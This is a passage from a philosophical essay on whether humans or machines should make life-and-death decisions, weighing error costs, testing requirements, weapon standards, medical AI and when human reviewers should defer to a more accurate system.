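Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, doubts that a weapon could use abstention well. He argues that recognizing that an attack raises a difficult ethical question takes the same judgment as answering it, so a machine that we can't trust to answer the question can't be trusted to identify when a human should. This seems too strong as a general claim. A student can often tell that an exam question is too hard for her, and engineers can check whether a system's errors fall mostly where its confidence is low. But Sparrow is right about kinds of cases that are new to the system. The confidence of KataGo,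 the Go program, stayed high until just before it lost, so none of these rules would have referred the decision to a human. Sparrow also points out that a weapon that must refer decisions to a human loses much of its military value, which lies in acting quickly and in working where communications fail.

### Comparing the person, the machine and both together

Choosing who should decide a class of cases requires adding up the harm that each arrangement would do. For example, in 10,000 decisions about whether to attack, a soldier alone might make 400 errors, a machine alone 200, and a machine that needs a soldier's approval for every attack 300. The approval step adds errors because the soldier overrules more correct decisions than incorrect ones. If all errors were equally bad, the army should let the machine decide.

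The table splits these invented totals by type of error and then counts each wrongful attack as ten times as bad as a missed combatant.

| Who decides | Wrongful attacks | Missed combatants | All errors | Harm when a wrongful attack counts as 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier alone | 40 | 360 | 400 | 760 |
| Machine alone | 120 | 80 | 200 | 1,280 |
| Machine, with a soldier approving each attack | 30 | 270 | 300 | 570 |

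The machine alone now comes last. The approving soldier stops 90 of its 120 wrongful attacks but also blocks 190 attacks on real combatants. This reduces total harm if a wrongful attack is ten times as bad as a miss. It would increase total harm if a wrongful attack were less than about 2.1 times as bad (190 ÷ 90). If a miss were ten times as bad as a false alarm, as it may be in cancer screening, the machine alone would do far less harm (920) than the reviewed machine (2,730) or the person (3,640).

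How well real reviewers do depends on the task. The soldier in this example only makes attacks rarer, which the army could also do by raising the machine's cut-off. If a higher cut-off reduced wrongful attacks to 30 and missed fewer than 270 combatants, the machine alone would be better than the machine with a reviewer. A fair comparison therefore gives every arrangement its best cut-off, based on how bad a wrongful attack is relative to a missed combatant. Reviewers are most useful when they catch mistakes that the machine makes with high confidence, which no cut-off would remove.

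The result also depends on which cases the class includes. Wood, in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, argues that no weapon has a single reliability score, because a rifle that hardly ever jams in a temperate forest may jam often in a sandy desert. He also discusses the anti-radiation missile, which generally homes in on the strongest radio source and can't tell a military radar from a civilian transmitter. It makes few errors of this kind where all the transmitters are military, but in a mixed area it will predictably hit civilian ones. Wood blames such a hit on the people who used the missile there. An army could let the machine decide in the first setting and have a human decide in the second.

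Wood also thinks we should compare soldiers who use autonomous weapons with soldiers who use ordinary ones, rather than machines with people, because people choose, maintain and deploy every autonomous weapon. This comparison is more realistic but makes testing harder, since results from an expert crew may not hold for a poorly trained one.

### How much testing is enough

A system that has never failed might still fail in the future. If it fails at a rate F, its chance of completing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − F) to the power n. Statisticians commonly set a 95% upper limit on F at the rate where a record with no failures would have a 5% chance of occurring. For small rates, this limit is about 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is called the rule of three. By this rule, 100 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure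 rate of about 3%.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death, a distance over which human drivers would have three on average. Driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, 100 cars would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

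Showing that the cars are better takes much longer. If they were 20% safer, the company would need to drive them about 5 billion miles for an even chance of proving it, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. Over 11 billion miles, about 124 deaths would be expected at the human rate and 99 at the cars' rate, and with fewer deaths it is hard to tell a real difference from luck. For cars that were 5% safer, the distance rises to 215 billion miles. The human rate also changes over time, and had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

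Injuries are much more common than deaths, so detecting an improvement in them takes less driving. A 20% improvement in reported injuries would take 161 million miles to detect, and a larger one would take far fewer. Google's cars had driven only 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote, but robotaxi fleets such as Waymo's have since driven enough miles for these comparisons.

The 275-million-mile figure holds only if nobody has any other evidence of the car's safety. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who defends the calculation on that condition and adds that the car and its use must also stay the same. But companies update their software and move into new cities. Strictly, each change restarts the count unless engineers can show that it could not have made the car less safe. Kalra and Paddock concluded that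 test-driving alone can't settle whether the cars are safe. They recommended simulations, tests of chosen scenarios, pilot projects, and regulations designed to change as evidence comes in.

For a weapon, the number of trials may be less of an obstacle than their realism. In the earlier example, for nine in ten of its flags to be right, a system could wrongly flag only about one non-combatant in 900. To show this, by the rule of three, it would have to be tested on about 2,700 non-combatants without wrongly flagging any, or on about 4,300 if it wrongly flagged one. An army could find 2,700 volunteers, but they would not behave like people in a real war.

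In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues suggest a way to handle such weak evidence. They rate a risk by its severity and likelihood, and raise the likelihood if the knowledge behind it is poor. A weapon that seems unlikely to hit the wrong target, but on little evidence, may get the same rating as one with a higher but well-established likelihood of doing so. This is sensible, although how far to raise the likelihood is a matter of judgment.

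People will die unnecessarily if a regulator approves a system that is worse than humans, and also if strict testing holds back one that is better. The usual 95% confidence level is a convention that doesn't weigh these mistakes against each other. Kalra and Paddock note that car makers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components, and at that level a company would need only about 64 million miles without a death. How much testing to require depends, like the case threshold, on how much worse one mistake is than the other.

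### Better than which person?

The most common benchmark is the average person. Some would allow self-driving cars on the road even before they reach it. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) gives the argument that early use might help the cars improve faster and so save more lives overall, and the counterargument that a crash by an unready car could cause a backlash big enough to stop the industry.

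But hardly anybody is an average driver. According to Kalra and Paddock, alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal American crashes and distraction in 10%. A self-driving car that only matched the overall death rate would be much safer than a drunk driver and probably more dangerous than a sober and attentive one, so whether it saved lives would depend on which drivers it replaced.

A stricter benchmark requires the machine to outperform the best person, which can lead to deaths if that person isn't available. The commercial mammography system that outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists would fail this test. A hospital that applied the test would leave most women with a radiologist who reads mammograms less accurately than the software. The top score among 101 people is also partly luck, so the top scorer would probably do a little worse next time. The benchmark makes sense for rare decisions that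 can wait for the best expert. For most others, the machine should be compared with the person who would otherwise decide.

Anderson and Anderson (2019), in *How Should AI Be Developed, Validated, and Implemented in Patient Care?*, discuss a Google program that looked for breast cancer in images of lymph nodes. It found 92.4% of the tumors, while human pathologists found 73.2%. They argue that if the program has learned from a sufficiently varied group of patients, its higher detection rate matters most, and patients would not mind that nobody knows how it achieves it. They think the program could replace pathologists in this task if it ever found close to 100% of tumors and people still found far fewer. Until then, they favor using both, because the program and the pathologist may make different mistakes.

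They acknowledge that the 73.2% is weak evidence about pathologists in general, because it came from one pathologist looking at one set of slides. Their criterion has another weakness, because a program could detect every cancer by flagging every slide. They call the program's false positives negligible, citing eight for a slide divided into 100,000 patches. That is a tiny share of the patches, but if it means eight false alarms on a typical slide, the program working alone would report cancer in many healthy patients, and a pathologist would have to check each alarm. That may be acceptable in a program that assists a pathologist, but not in one that replaces her.

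### Standards for weapons

*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that an autonomous weapon is good enough if it follows the laws of war as well as the average system with a human in the loop, such as a remotely piloted drone. States would then have a duty to use it, because it spares their own soldiers physical danger and the psychological and moral burden of killing. Under this low standard, the side that owns the weapon may get all of the benefit, while civilians near the target are no safer than before.

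Arkin (2010), in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, argues that a robot must behave better in battle than soldiers do, though not perfectly, so that fewer non-combatants die. He points out that a robot feels no fear or rage, and that it can hold fire when it is unsure because it does not have to protect itself. People under stress also tend to fit new information to what they already expect, which may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

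The standard can count for or against autonomous weapons. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robotic Weapons Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, Arkin thinks there may be a moral imperative to use robots that comply with the law better than people do. In Communications of the ACM, he wrote that he would not oppose a ban if they could not reduce non-combatant casualties, and he supported a moratorium in the meantime. The machine in the table above would fail his test because it makes three times as many wrongful attacks as the soldier, even though it makes half as many errors overall.

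Sparrow rejects the comparison with soldiers altogether. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse himself by pointing out that others kill three. Soldiers could always avoid deliberate or negligent attacks on civilians, so we may expect them to comply perfectly even though they seldom do. Sparrow thinks Arkin's standard works only for someone who cares only about the number of deaths.

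Sparrow's example is convincing about the soldier, but the commander has to choose a standard. If she knows that her soldiers will probably kill three civilians and that a machine would kill two, demanding perfection won't prevent those deaths. Sparrow could answer that the soldiers' wrongs are their own, whereas a commander who sends a machine she knows will kill civilians wrongs them herself. But if she is also answerable for what she can foresee her soldiers doing, choosing the option with more deaths is hard to defend. Sparrow accepts that machines may be able to tell military from civilian objects reliably in restricted settings such as air-to-air combat and anti-submarine warfare.

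Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, propose judging military robots by the risk they pose to non-combatants, not by the total number of deaths. They borrow from engineering the idea of a "tolerance level", the degree of reliability that a bridge or a drug must achieve. If a malaria drug may cause hallucinations in no more than 1 in 1,000 patients, one hallucinating patient doesn't show that it has failed. Similarly, they think it could be permissible to use a robot that attacked, say, one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. The risk of unjust death for non-combatants on the other side would have to be lower than with an all-human force, and as low as technology allows.

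Simpson and Müller use imaginary policies to explain why they look at each group's risk. In a population of 20 million, everybody has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 people will die on average. One policy halves everyone's risk, which leaves 20 deaths. Another nearly eliminates the risk for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million. It leaves only 11 deaths, but it is objectionable because it puts some people in greater danger for the benefit of others. A third policy removes the risk for 10 million people and halves it for the rest. It leaves 10 deaths, and although the gains are unequal, nobody is worse off. Simpson and Müller think that good enough robots would resemble the third policy, removing the risk for soldiers, who would stay at home, and reducing it for foreign civilians.

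This is probably the best of the proposed standards, but an army could easily apply it badly. Risk could fall on average but rise for some people. Sparrow mentions that in many conflict zones men carry weapons as a matter of honor, and a machine that was safer for civilians in general might be more dangerous for these men, which would amount to the second policy again. The risk also depends on how often the army attacks. If a machine makes half as many mistakes per attack but is so cheap and safe to use that the army attacks three times as often, the danger to civilians rises by half.

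Taken literally, the demand for the lowest feasible risk would rule out almost any weapon, because next year's model will be better. Simpson and Müller also speak of what is reasonably possible, which is easier to apply. Even so, their conditions may require a human in the loop when accuracy alone would not. In the table, there are 40 wrongful attacks with the soldier, 30 with the reviewed machine and 120 with the machine alone. Only the reviewed machine meets the first condition, and it would meet the second only if no other feasible arrangement did better.

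### Whether anyone can put a cost on a wrongful killing

These calculations need a number for how much worse one error is than another, and there is no agreed number for wrongful killing. Blanchard and colleagues present a formula that weighs a weapon's interference with a principle, such as sparing civilians, against the interests the weapon serves. They choose not to put numbers into it, because states have not agreed on the risks and the numbers could seem arbitrary. They propose a grid of categories instead, but categories can be arbitrary too. In their illustrative grid, a risk of the most severe harm counts as "low" at any likelihood up to 20%, so a one-in-six chance gets the same rating as one in a million.

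A common reply is that armies already weigh wrongful killings against missed combatants, whether they admit it or not. Rules of engagement, the orders that govern when soldiers may fire, rarely require certainty, since soldiers who waited for it would hardly ever fire. If a soldier may fire when he is 90% sure, working backwards through the formula gives a ratio of p ÷ (1 − p), or 0.9 ÷ 0.1, so the rule treats a wrongful killing as nine times as bad as a missed combatant. At 60%, the ratio is only 1.5. Rules that use words such as "reasonable" don't state the figure, but soldiers who follow them still fire at some level of doubt.

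The reply shows that refusing to name a number doesn't avoid the choice, but the number implied by past practice may still be wrong. Talbert and Wolfendale argue that when American forces kill civilians by accident, the killings often reflect a relative disregard for civilians' safety. They want militaries to treat non-combatants as moral equals when deciding how much risk to them is acceptable. If they are right, the number implied by past practice is too low.

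Not every rule expresses a trade-off. A soldier may believe that he must never kill an innocent person for the sake of a benefit, but that he does no wrong if he takes every reasonable care and kills one by mistake. He too will fire at some level of doubt, so the formula can assign a ratio to his behavior. But he never weighed the two deaths against each other, and he would not accept that avoiding nine missed combatants could make up for killing one civilian.

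An army can also use the calculation to check whether its standards are consistent. If it lets soldiers fire at 80% confidence but requires 99% from a machine, it is treating a wrongful killing as 4 times as bad as a miss when a soldier decides and 99 times as bad when a machine does. It may have a good reason, for instance that every copy of the machine would repeat the same mistake, or that the machine's stated confidence is less trustworthy. But these are doubts about whether the machine's 99% is accurate, and better testing could reduce them. If the army would still require 99% after such testing, its reason is not about accuracy.

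## What separates high-stakes from low-stakes decisions

An army that still demands more confidence from a well-tested machine than from a soldier must think that something besides accuracy matters when lives are at stake. That may simply be the size of the loss. A bank can let software refuse a loan on weaker evidence than an army needs to shoot someone, because a refused loan does much less harm than a death. If the size of the loss is all that matters, life-and-death decisions differ from others only in degree, and giving errors enough weight accounts for the difference. Otherwise, these decisions have some feature that no weighting of errors includes, such as the victim's lack of consent.

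### The worse the mistake, the stronger the evidence

Rudner (1953) offers an early argument that high-stakes and low-stakes decisions differ in degree. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* argues that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A factory needs far more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim inductive risk. The cost formula for a single decision quantifies the same idea.

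A scientist could try to avoid this judgment by reporting a probability and letting someone else decide whether it is high enough. An AI system could likewise report a 93% chance of cancer and leave the decision to the doctor. Rudner replied that anyone who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that this argument was flawed but defends its conclusion with stronger arguments.

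Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, replies more practically that the judgment often comes before there is any probability to report. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave rats the toxic chemical dioxin for two years and then examined slides of the rats' livers for tumors. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups examined the same slides and reached different conclusions about the cancer rates. Calling the doubtful slides cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous and leads to stricter regulation, while calling them healthy does the opposite. Software trained on one group's labels would also learn how that group settled its doubts, and a doctor could not see this in the software's probabilities.

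Knowing that a decision is high-stakes isn't enough to know which mistake to avoid. Douglas points out that emergency rooms accept many false alarms so that they miss few heart attacks, while courts let some guilty people go so that they convict few innocent ones.

Families deciding about life support can disagree about whether it is worse to miss a conscious patient or to wrongly identify one. *Medical AI, Inductive Risk, and the Communication of Uncertainty* (Birch, 2023) discusses a study of 104 intensive care patients with disorders of consciousness. Researchers told each patient to keep opening and closing a hand or to stop, and used software to infer from recordings of brain activity which command the patient had heard. The software did better than chance for 16 patients, which the researchers took as a sign of hidden awareness. At the significance level they used, about five patients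 would have passed by luck even if none had been responding. Birch thinks the researchers accepted this because they worried more about missing a conscious patient than about wrongly identifying one.

Many families would feel the same way. Others would fear that their relative was awake and suffering, and a false sign of awareness might lead them to stop treatment. Birch therefore objects to researchers or software designers choosing a single cut-off without the family. He would rather tell families the probability that their own relative is aware, and involve them when doctors choose the starting estimate behind it. In *Patient values and inductive risk in disorders of consciousness*, Wandrey (2025) worries about letting a patient's preferences influence the diagnostic method.

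Inductive risk explains why high stakes call for better evidence, but not why a human should still decide once the evidence is good enough. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, notes that people already let software trade stocks, assess loans and drive cars, and concludes that the stakes can't be what makes a decision unsuitable for a machine. People could be wrong to allow these uses, but if they are right about even one, any reason to keep other decisions from machines must rest on something besides the stakes.

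### Whether anyone can undo the error

A bank that wrongly refuses a loan can reconsider next week, but doctors who wrongly stop life support can't bring the patient back. Giving irreversible errors more weight accounts for this permanence fairly well. A guideline on medical AI cited in *Assessing Risk in Implementing New Artificial Intelligence Triage Tools* similarly measures an error's impact partly by how quickly people could discover and correct it.

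A death also ends the chance to learn more. Doctors who continue treatment may see within days whether the patient wakes up, while doctors who stop will never know whether they were wrong. That is a reason to wait even if stopping too early and continuing in vain seem equally bad.

But waiting can also close off options, so the calculation has to include what each choice rules out later. According to Birch, there may be only a short period when withdrawing a ventilator will lead to a quick death. Once the patient stabilizes, the family may be left with stopping food and fluids, where the law allows it, which causes a slow death that is often very distressing to watch.

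### Whether the person at risk agreed

Decisions differ in whether the person at risk has consented to that risk. A pedestrian hasn't agreed to bear the risk of a self-driving car's mistakes, whereas someone who lets an app choose a film has accepted that the evening may be dull. Simpson uses consent to explain why a patient may turn down a more accurate system that can't give reasons for its decisions, but a commander may not.

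Suppose an AI system recommends a treatment with an 80% chance of survival, but nobody can say why it works better. A doctor recommends another treatment, with a 75% chance, and can explain it. On Simpson's view, the patient may give up some safety to have a treatment they can understand, because the life at risk is their own. Now suppose a commander can follow an AI system's plan, under which 20 soldiers will die on average, or her own, which has the same chance of success but under which 25 will die on average. She may not choose her own plan just because she can explain it, since the added risk would fall on other people.

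Soldiers in a professional army consent to danger when they join, but on operations they have to follow orders, and nobody asks for their consent again. In return, their commanders must expose them only to the risks that the campaign requires. Simpson concludes that if an AI system's plan will achieve the objective better and at less risk to soldiers and civilians, and the military knows this, the commander has a duty to follow it. She has less right to act on her preference for human judgment when other people have more to lose, which is the opposite of the usual intuition that a human should keep control where the stakes are highest.

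In the argument's favor, a preference for explanations is hard to defend if five people die because of it. But a commander may want an explanation to find out whether the plan depends on a mistake, such as counting on a bridge that the enemy blew up that morning. In that case, asking for one protects her soldiers. The argument also assumes that the military knows the plan is better, and that condition is hard to meet. Simpson himself says that training can't fully establish how reliable such a system is, because a real enemy adapts.

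Unconscious patients fall between the two cases, because relatives usually have to choose for them. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which such surrogates misjudged the patient's preferences in a third to a half of cases. A daughter who rejects a more accurate prediction of her father's wishes because it came from a machine is in much the same position as the commander, unless her father would have rejected it too.

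If someone asks the person at risk what they value, the severity assigned to an error can reflect those values, but it doesn't determine whose values should count.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

A navigation app that sends drivers down a quiet street saves them a few minutes but makes the street worse for the people who live there. Military plans shift danger between soldiers in a similar way. Simpson argues that when an AI system recommends something no human commander would have chosen, it almost inevitably lowers the risk for some soldiers and raises it for others. For example, it might recommend sending tanks into a town where commanders would normally send infantry. The soldiers who face more danger may never learn that the plan shifted risk onto them.

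Adding up the expected harm from errors leaves out who bears it. Two plans that each kill ten people on average get the same score, even if the dead are soldiers under one plan and civilians under the other. Planners can correct this by calculating the risk for each group separately, as Simpson and Müller do, but they then have to decide which ways of sharing the risk are fair, which they can't determine from the total.

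### Killing and failing to save

Many people think killing someone is worse than failing to save someone, just as throwing away a stranger's umbrella seems worse than failing to run after her when she leaves it on a train, although she gets equally wet. The amount of harm each kind of error causes could alone explain how emergency rooms make decisions, because a false alarm there usually means a few hours of tests. This is so even though the emergency rooms and courts that Douglas compares may seem to distinguish between causing harm and failing to prevent it.

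An army that believes killing is worse than failing to prevent a death can give wrongful killings more weight. That works for people who think killing is, say, ten times as bad, but not for people who refuse to trade one kind of death against the other at all.

### One decision or thousands

A hospital that reads 10,000 mammograms a year can count its errors and adjust its cut-off. Some decisions have no record of past errors to learn from. Rudner mentions the scientists who built the first atomic bomb and had to accept, before they tested it, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. He wondered how high a probability they had demanded, and whether they had thought of the question in those terms.

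*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a White House policy that forbids agencies from using AI to remove the human from the loop for actions critical to the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. This policy can't depend on measurements showing that humans make these decisions better than AI, since nobody has a track record of deciding whether to start a nuclear war.

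Average harm also doesn't show whether deaths come one at a time or all at once. A thousand decisions that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing one person will kill one person on average. A single decision with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a thousand people has the same average, but it could wipe out a village. A government can reasonably fear the second risk more, and a flaw shared by every copy of a program can turn the first kind of risk into something like the second.

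### Choices without a correct answer

Kozlovski thinks the important difference is whether a decision has a right answer. Suppose someone is choosing between a secure job as an accountant and a more satisfying one as a musician, and can't say that either is better. If the jobs were exactly equal, an extra $500 a year for the accountant would make accounting the better choice. It usually doesn't, so the jobs aren't equal, but neither is better. Kozlovski, following the philosopher Ruth Chang, says the person then has to commit to one kind of life, and that handing the choice to a machine gives up the power to make that commitment.

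The choice between a longer life and a less painful one may have no right answer, in which case neither option is an error and there is no harm from error to count. But many decisions that will never kill anyone also have no right answer, while the question of whether a man is a combatant usually has one, even if nobody can find it out. So Kozlovski's argument applies better to choosing a career than to deciding whether a weapon should target someone.

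None of these differences is unique to life-and-death decisions. Death is unusual because it is permanent and the person who dies can't be compensated, but treating it as a very great harm largely accounts for this. Whether people consent to a risk and whether they share it do seem to be differences in kind, but they separate a patient from a bystander, or a driver from a pedestrian, even when nobody's life is in danger.

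### Haste and the white van

High stakes could also count against human review. Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues this in an article for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy. In traffic management or routine policing, he writes, people can sometimes catch a system's errors because the errors are visible, a delay does little harm and someone can revisit the decision. In combat, people have little time or information, and a mistake may be final. He concludes that a last-minute human override is least reliable in the situations where people most want one.

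Santoro gives the example of a white van in a combat zone. Intelligence reports have linked a white van to a threat, but contain little else that anyone can confirm. One then appears, which may be carrying explosives or may be harmless. Soldiers look at how it moves, when it appeared, how close it is to known threats and whether it is behaving unusually for the area. Santoro rejects the common claim that this kind of judgment has to stay with soldiers. He argues that if the cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, developers can in principle build them into a model. If they aren't, he says, the soldier is relying on intuition while tired and under stress.

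Santoro would therefore have people decide, before deployment, how much risk of killing civilians to accept to avoid missing a threat. They would base that decision on military doctrine, the rules of engagement, and legal and political accountability. During operations, they would watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as a change in the pattern of its attacks, instead of second-guessing each attack.

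Base rates support the first part. If 20 of 1,000 white vans are hostile, a system with 90% sensitivity and specificity will be right about only 16% of the vans it flags. If a wrongful attack is ten times as bad as a missed threat, an attack would require at least a 91% chance that the van is hostile. A rule that forbids attacks on such weak evidence would spare far more harmless vans than a soldier with five seconds to judge each one. The rule could also require soldiers to follow the van and learn more, because some of the haste in war results from how armies choose to operate.

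His low opinion of last-minute review also has support. Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* that human oversight of military AI often meets the requirement for a human in the loop in name only, because automation bias, incentives and political pressure undermine it. Simpson imagines a ship's defense system that has to hit 1,000 targets in five seconds. An operator stays in the loop by holding down a button to approve, but she has no time to judge any of the targets.

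The argument about cues is less convincing. A soldier near the van may see a child in the back seat who is hidden from the system's camera, or may know the driver. Developers could in principle build a model to use these cues, but it can't use them if it never receives them. Santoro limits his claim to an operator who has no more information than the system, so it doesn't cover a reviewer with a separate source. Limited information also makes both the soldier and the system less reliable. Santoro gives no error rates for either, so his argument shows that human review may be weak in combat, but not that the system would do better alone.

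ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) is also concerned with military effectiveness but reaches the opposite conclusion. It calls on Congress to pass a law requiring a minimum of human involvement in decisions to use lethal force.

### When there is time to think

Santoro's argument depends on haste, but many life-and-death decisions are slow. *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest* (Benghanem, Pruvost-Robieux and colleagues, 2026) says doctors should wait at least 72 hours before they assess a comatose patient's chance of recovery after a cardiac arrest. Nearly half of the survivors are still unconscious at that point, and some wake up 12 to 25 days after their hearts restart. *The neurological phoenix* explains that European guidelines from 2025 require at least two signs that agree before doctors predict a poor outcome, and call for longer observation when the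 outcome is unclear. A reviewer here has time to order another test, ask a colleague and talk to the family.

These guidelines also show that setting limits in advance doesn't have to replace human review. The profession has chosen to avoid false predictions of a poor outcome, and a doctor still considers each patient. The guidelines therefore favor signs that rarely produce such predictions, even though these signs miss many patients who will do badly. If neither the pupils nor the corneas react after 72 hours, for example, the specificity for a poor outcome is 100% in the studies that Benghanem and colleagues review, but the sensitivity is only 20%.

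Having time to decide doesn't guarantee a good decision, however. In January 2026, UPMC, a Pittsburgh hospital group, described a study of more than 500 patients with severe traumatic brain injuries. Its results suggest that more than one in three might have regained partial independence if doctors had not withdrawn life support. This estimate comes from comparisons with patients whose treatment continued, and nobody can check it for the patients who died. *Machine Learning Models to Predict Withdrawal of Life-sustaining Therapy* notes that the rate of withdrawal varies considerably between centers, so a patient's survival may depend partly on which hospital treats them.

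A more accurate prediction would help here, and a person has time to consider it, but even a perfect prediction would not settle what counts as an acceptable life. Prince and colleagues think that AI should be at least as accurate as humans are now before anyone uses it in such decisions, and that doctors or courts should keep final responsibility.

### What monitoring can miss

The second part of Santoro's proposal, monitoring for systemic failure, works only if failures show up in the data. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of harm that could be missed. A hypothetical hospital wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumor is growing, and treats only the patients with slow-growing tumors,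 who are likely to live longest. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who would have benefited most go without it and die sooner, as the model predicted. The gap in survival between the two groups widens, and the model appears to distinguish them at least as well as before.

A monitor who checked only the model's accuracy would see a success. To find the harm, the hospital would have to compare the patients with similar ones who received the treatment. An army has the same problem if its strikes destroy the evidence of who was in the van. It would have to investigate the strikes independently of the system's records.

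Doctors' predictions can also be self-fulfilling, since patients whom doctors expect to die often die because treatment stops. This may not fully explain why the predictions come true. Benghanem and colleagues cite studies from countries where doctors don't routinely withdraw life support, and the usual signs predicted outcomes about as well there.

### Situations the designers did not foresee

Santoro anticipates the objection that every battle is different. He asks why, if a situation is too new for a model trained on extensive data, one soldier under extreme pressure should do better. He thinks rules set in advance matter most in such moments, because intuition is most likely to fail then.

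Sometimes the soldier does better. A human beginner can learn to avoid the trap that kept beating KataGo, and the Marine colonel in Somalia was right not to fire at the three tanks. These two examples don't show how often people handle surprises well, but they do show that a person can use knowledge from outside the task, which a narrow system doesn't have. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that AI-based weapons may misidentify targets in unfamiliar conditions and become less accurate after deployment.

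A rule can also become outdated without anyone noticing. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model used to decide who may receive ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival, and the model predicts a lower chance for people who have had stem-cell transplants. ECMO then improves enough to save some of them, but because none receive it, the hospital never collects the data that would show this. A doctor free to make exceptions might discover the improvement, but might also put some patients through a burdensome treatment that doesn't help them.

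Designers can choose in advance what the system does when it doesn't recognize a situation. If the target is a van that soldiers can follow for another hour, the system can hold fire and call a person. A ship under missile attack has no safe default, because the missiles may sink it if the system holds fire, and there is no time to call anyone.

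## Whether a human who can overrule a better machine improves the result

When there is time to call a person, hospitals and armies usually let that person overrule the machine. They expect this to help because the person will catch some of the machine's mistakes, but the person will also reject some of its correct answers. If the machine is usually right, the person has far more chances to reject a correct answer than to catch a mistake.

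### The argument from the track record

Philosophers first discussed this problem with human experts in mind. A patient who thinks his rash is harmless, and whose doctor disagrees, can either weigh her opinion against his own or adopt hers. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, traces one argument for adopting hers to Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. The argument is that if another source is reliably right more often than you are, you will be right most often by adopting its answers, because mixing in your own view makes the result less accurate.

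Suppose a machine answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a doctor answers 80%, and that their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, they will disagree on 260. The machine is right in 180 of these and the doctor in 80. If she always accepts the machine's answer, 900 of the final answers are correct. If she always keeps her own, 800 are. If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, 850 are correct.

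She can still improve on the machine if she can tell the 80 disagreements in which she is right from the 180 in which the machine is right. Suppose she overrules it in 70 of the 260 disagreements. If she is right in 50 of those 70, the number of correct decisions rises from 900 to 930. If she is right in only 20, it falls to 870. Her own accuracy is 80% either way, so the result depends on how well she spots the machine's errors, which is a different skill from answering the question herself.

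In general, let p be the machine's accuracy, w the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer overrules, and r the share of its right answers that she overrules. For yes-or-no questions, the accuracy after review is p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × w. This is higher than p when:

w ÷ r > p ÷ (1 − p)

The more accurate the machine, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve the result. If the machine is 90% accurate, she must be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one, and if it is 99% accurate, more than 99 times as likely.

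The condition treats all errors as equally bad. But if a wrongful killing is much worse than a missed combatant, a soldier who can only veto attacks may reduce the harm even if most of his vetoes are mistakes. The soldier in the earlier example stopped 90 wrongful attacks but also blocked 190 justified ones.

### When to stop deferring

Lange accepts that some narrow systems may be reliable enough to count as authorities, but thinks it is riskier to replace one's own reasons with their output than with a human expert's opinion. A good record can make a system look infallible, so users may assume its output already accounts for whatever they know. An expert facing a question beyond her knowledge may hesitate or contradict herself, but software often gives no such warning. A doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained answer also has no reasoning left to rely on.

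He therefore treats the output as one reason among others. It is still a weighty one, because the user should defer to the system (accept its verdict because it is more reliable) unless at least one of these conditions holds:

- The case lies outside the domain in which the system has proved reliable.
- Evidence suggests that the system is biased or keeps making the same error.
- A human or AI authority of comparable reliability disagrees.
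- The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

This is closer to the track-record argument than it looks, because a record on adults is weak evidence about children. Someone who defers to a machine because of its record can consistently stop deferring in cases the record doesn't cover. Lange's list also doesn't give reviewers a general license to disagree. A radiologist who is less accurate than the software has no grounds for overruling it just because she reads a scan differently. She does have grounds if she knows that the patient had a biopsy last month and that the suspicious mark is probably the scar.

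A hospital can deal with many of the items on the list before any patient arrives. It can avoid using software tested on adults to read children's scans, correct a known bias, and run a second program on every image. But often only someone close to the patient has evidence about the individual case. The case for a human reviewer is therefore stronger when she has her own source of information than when she looks at the same image as the software.

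Lange thinks his conditions give a reason for human control that doesn't depend on moral values, since someone has to notice when the conditions hold. Experiments are needed to test whether people do notice.

### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

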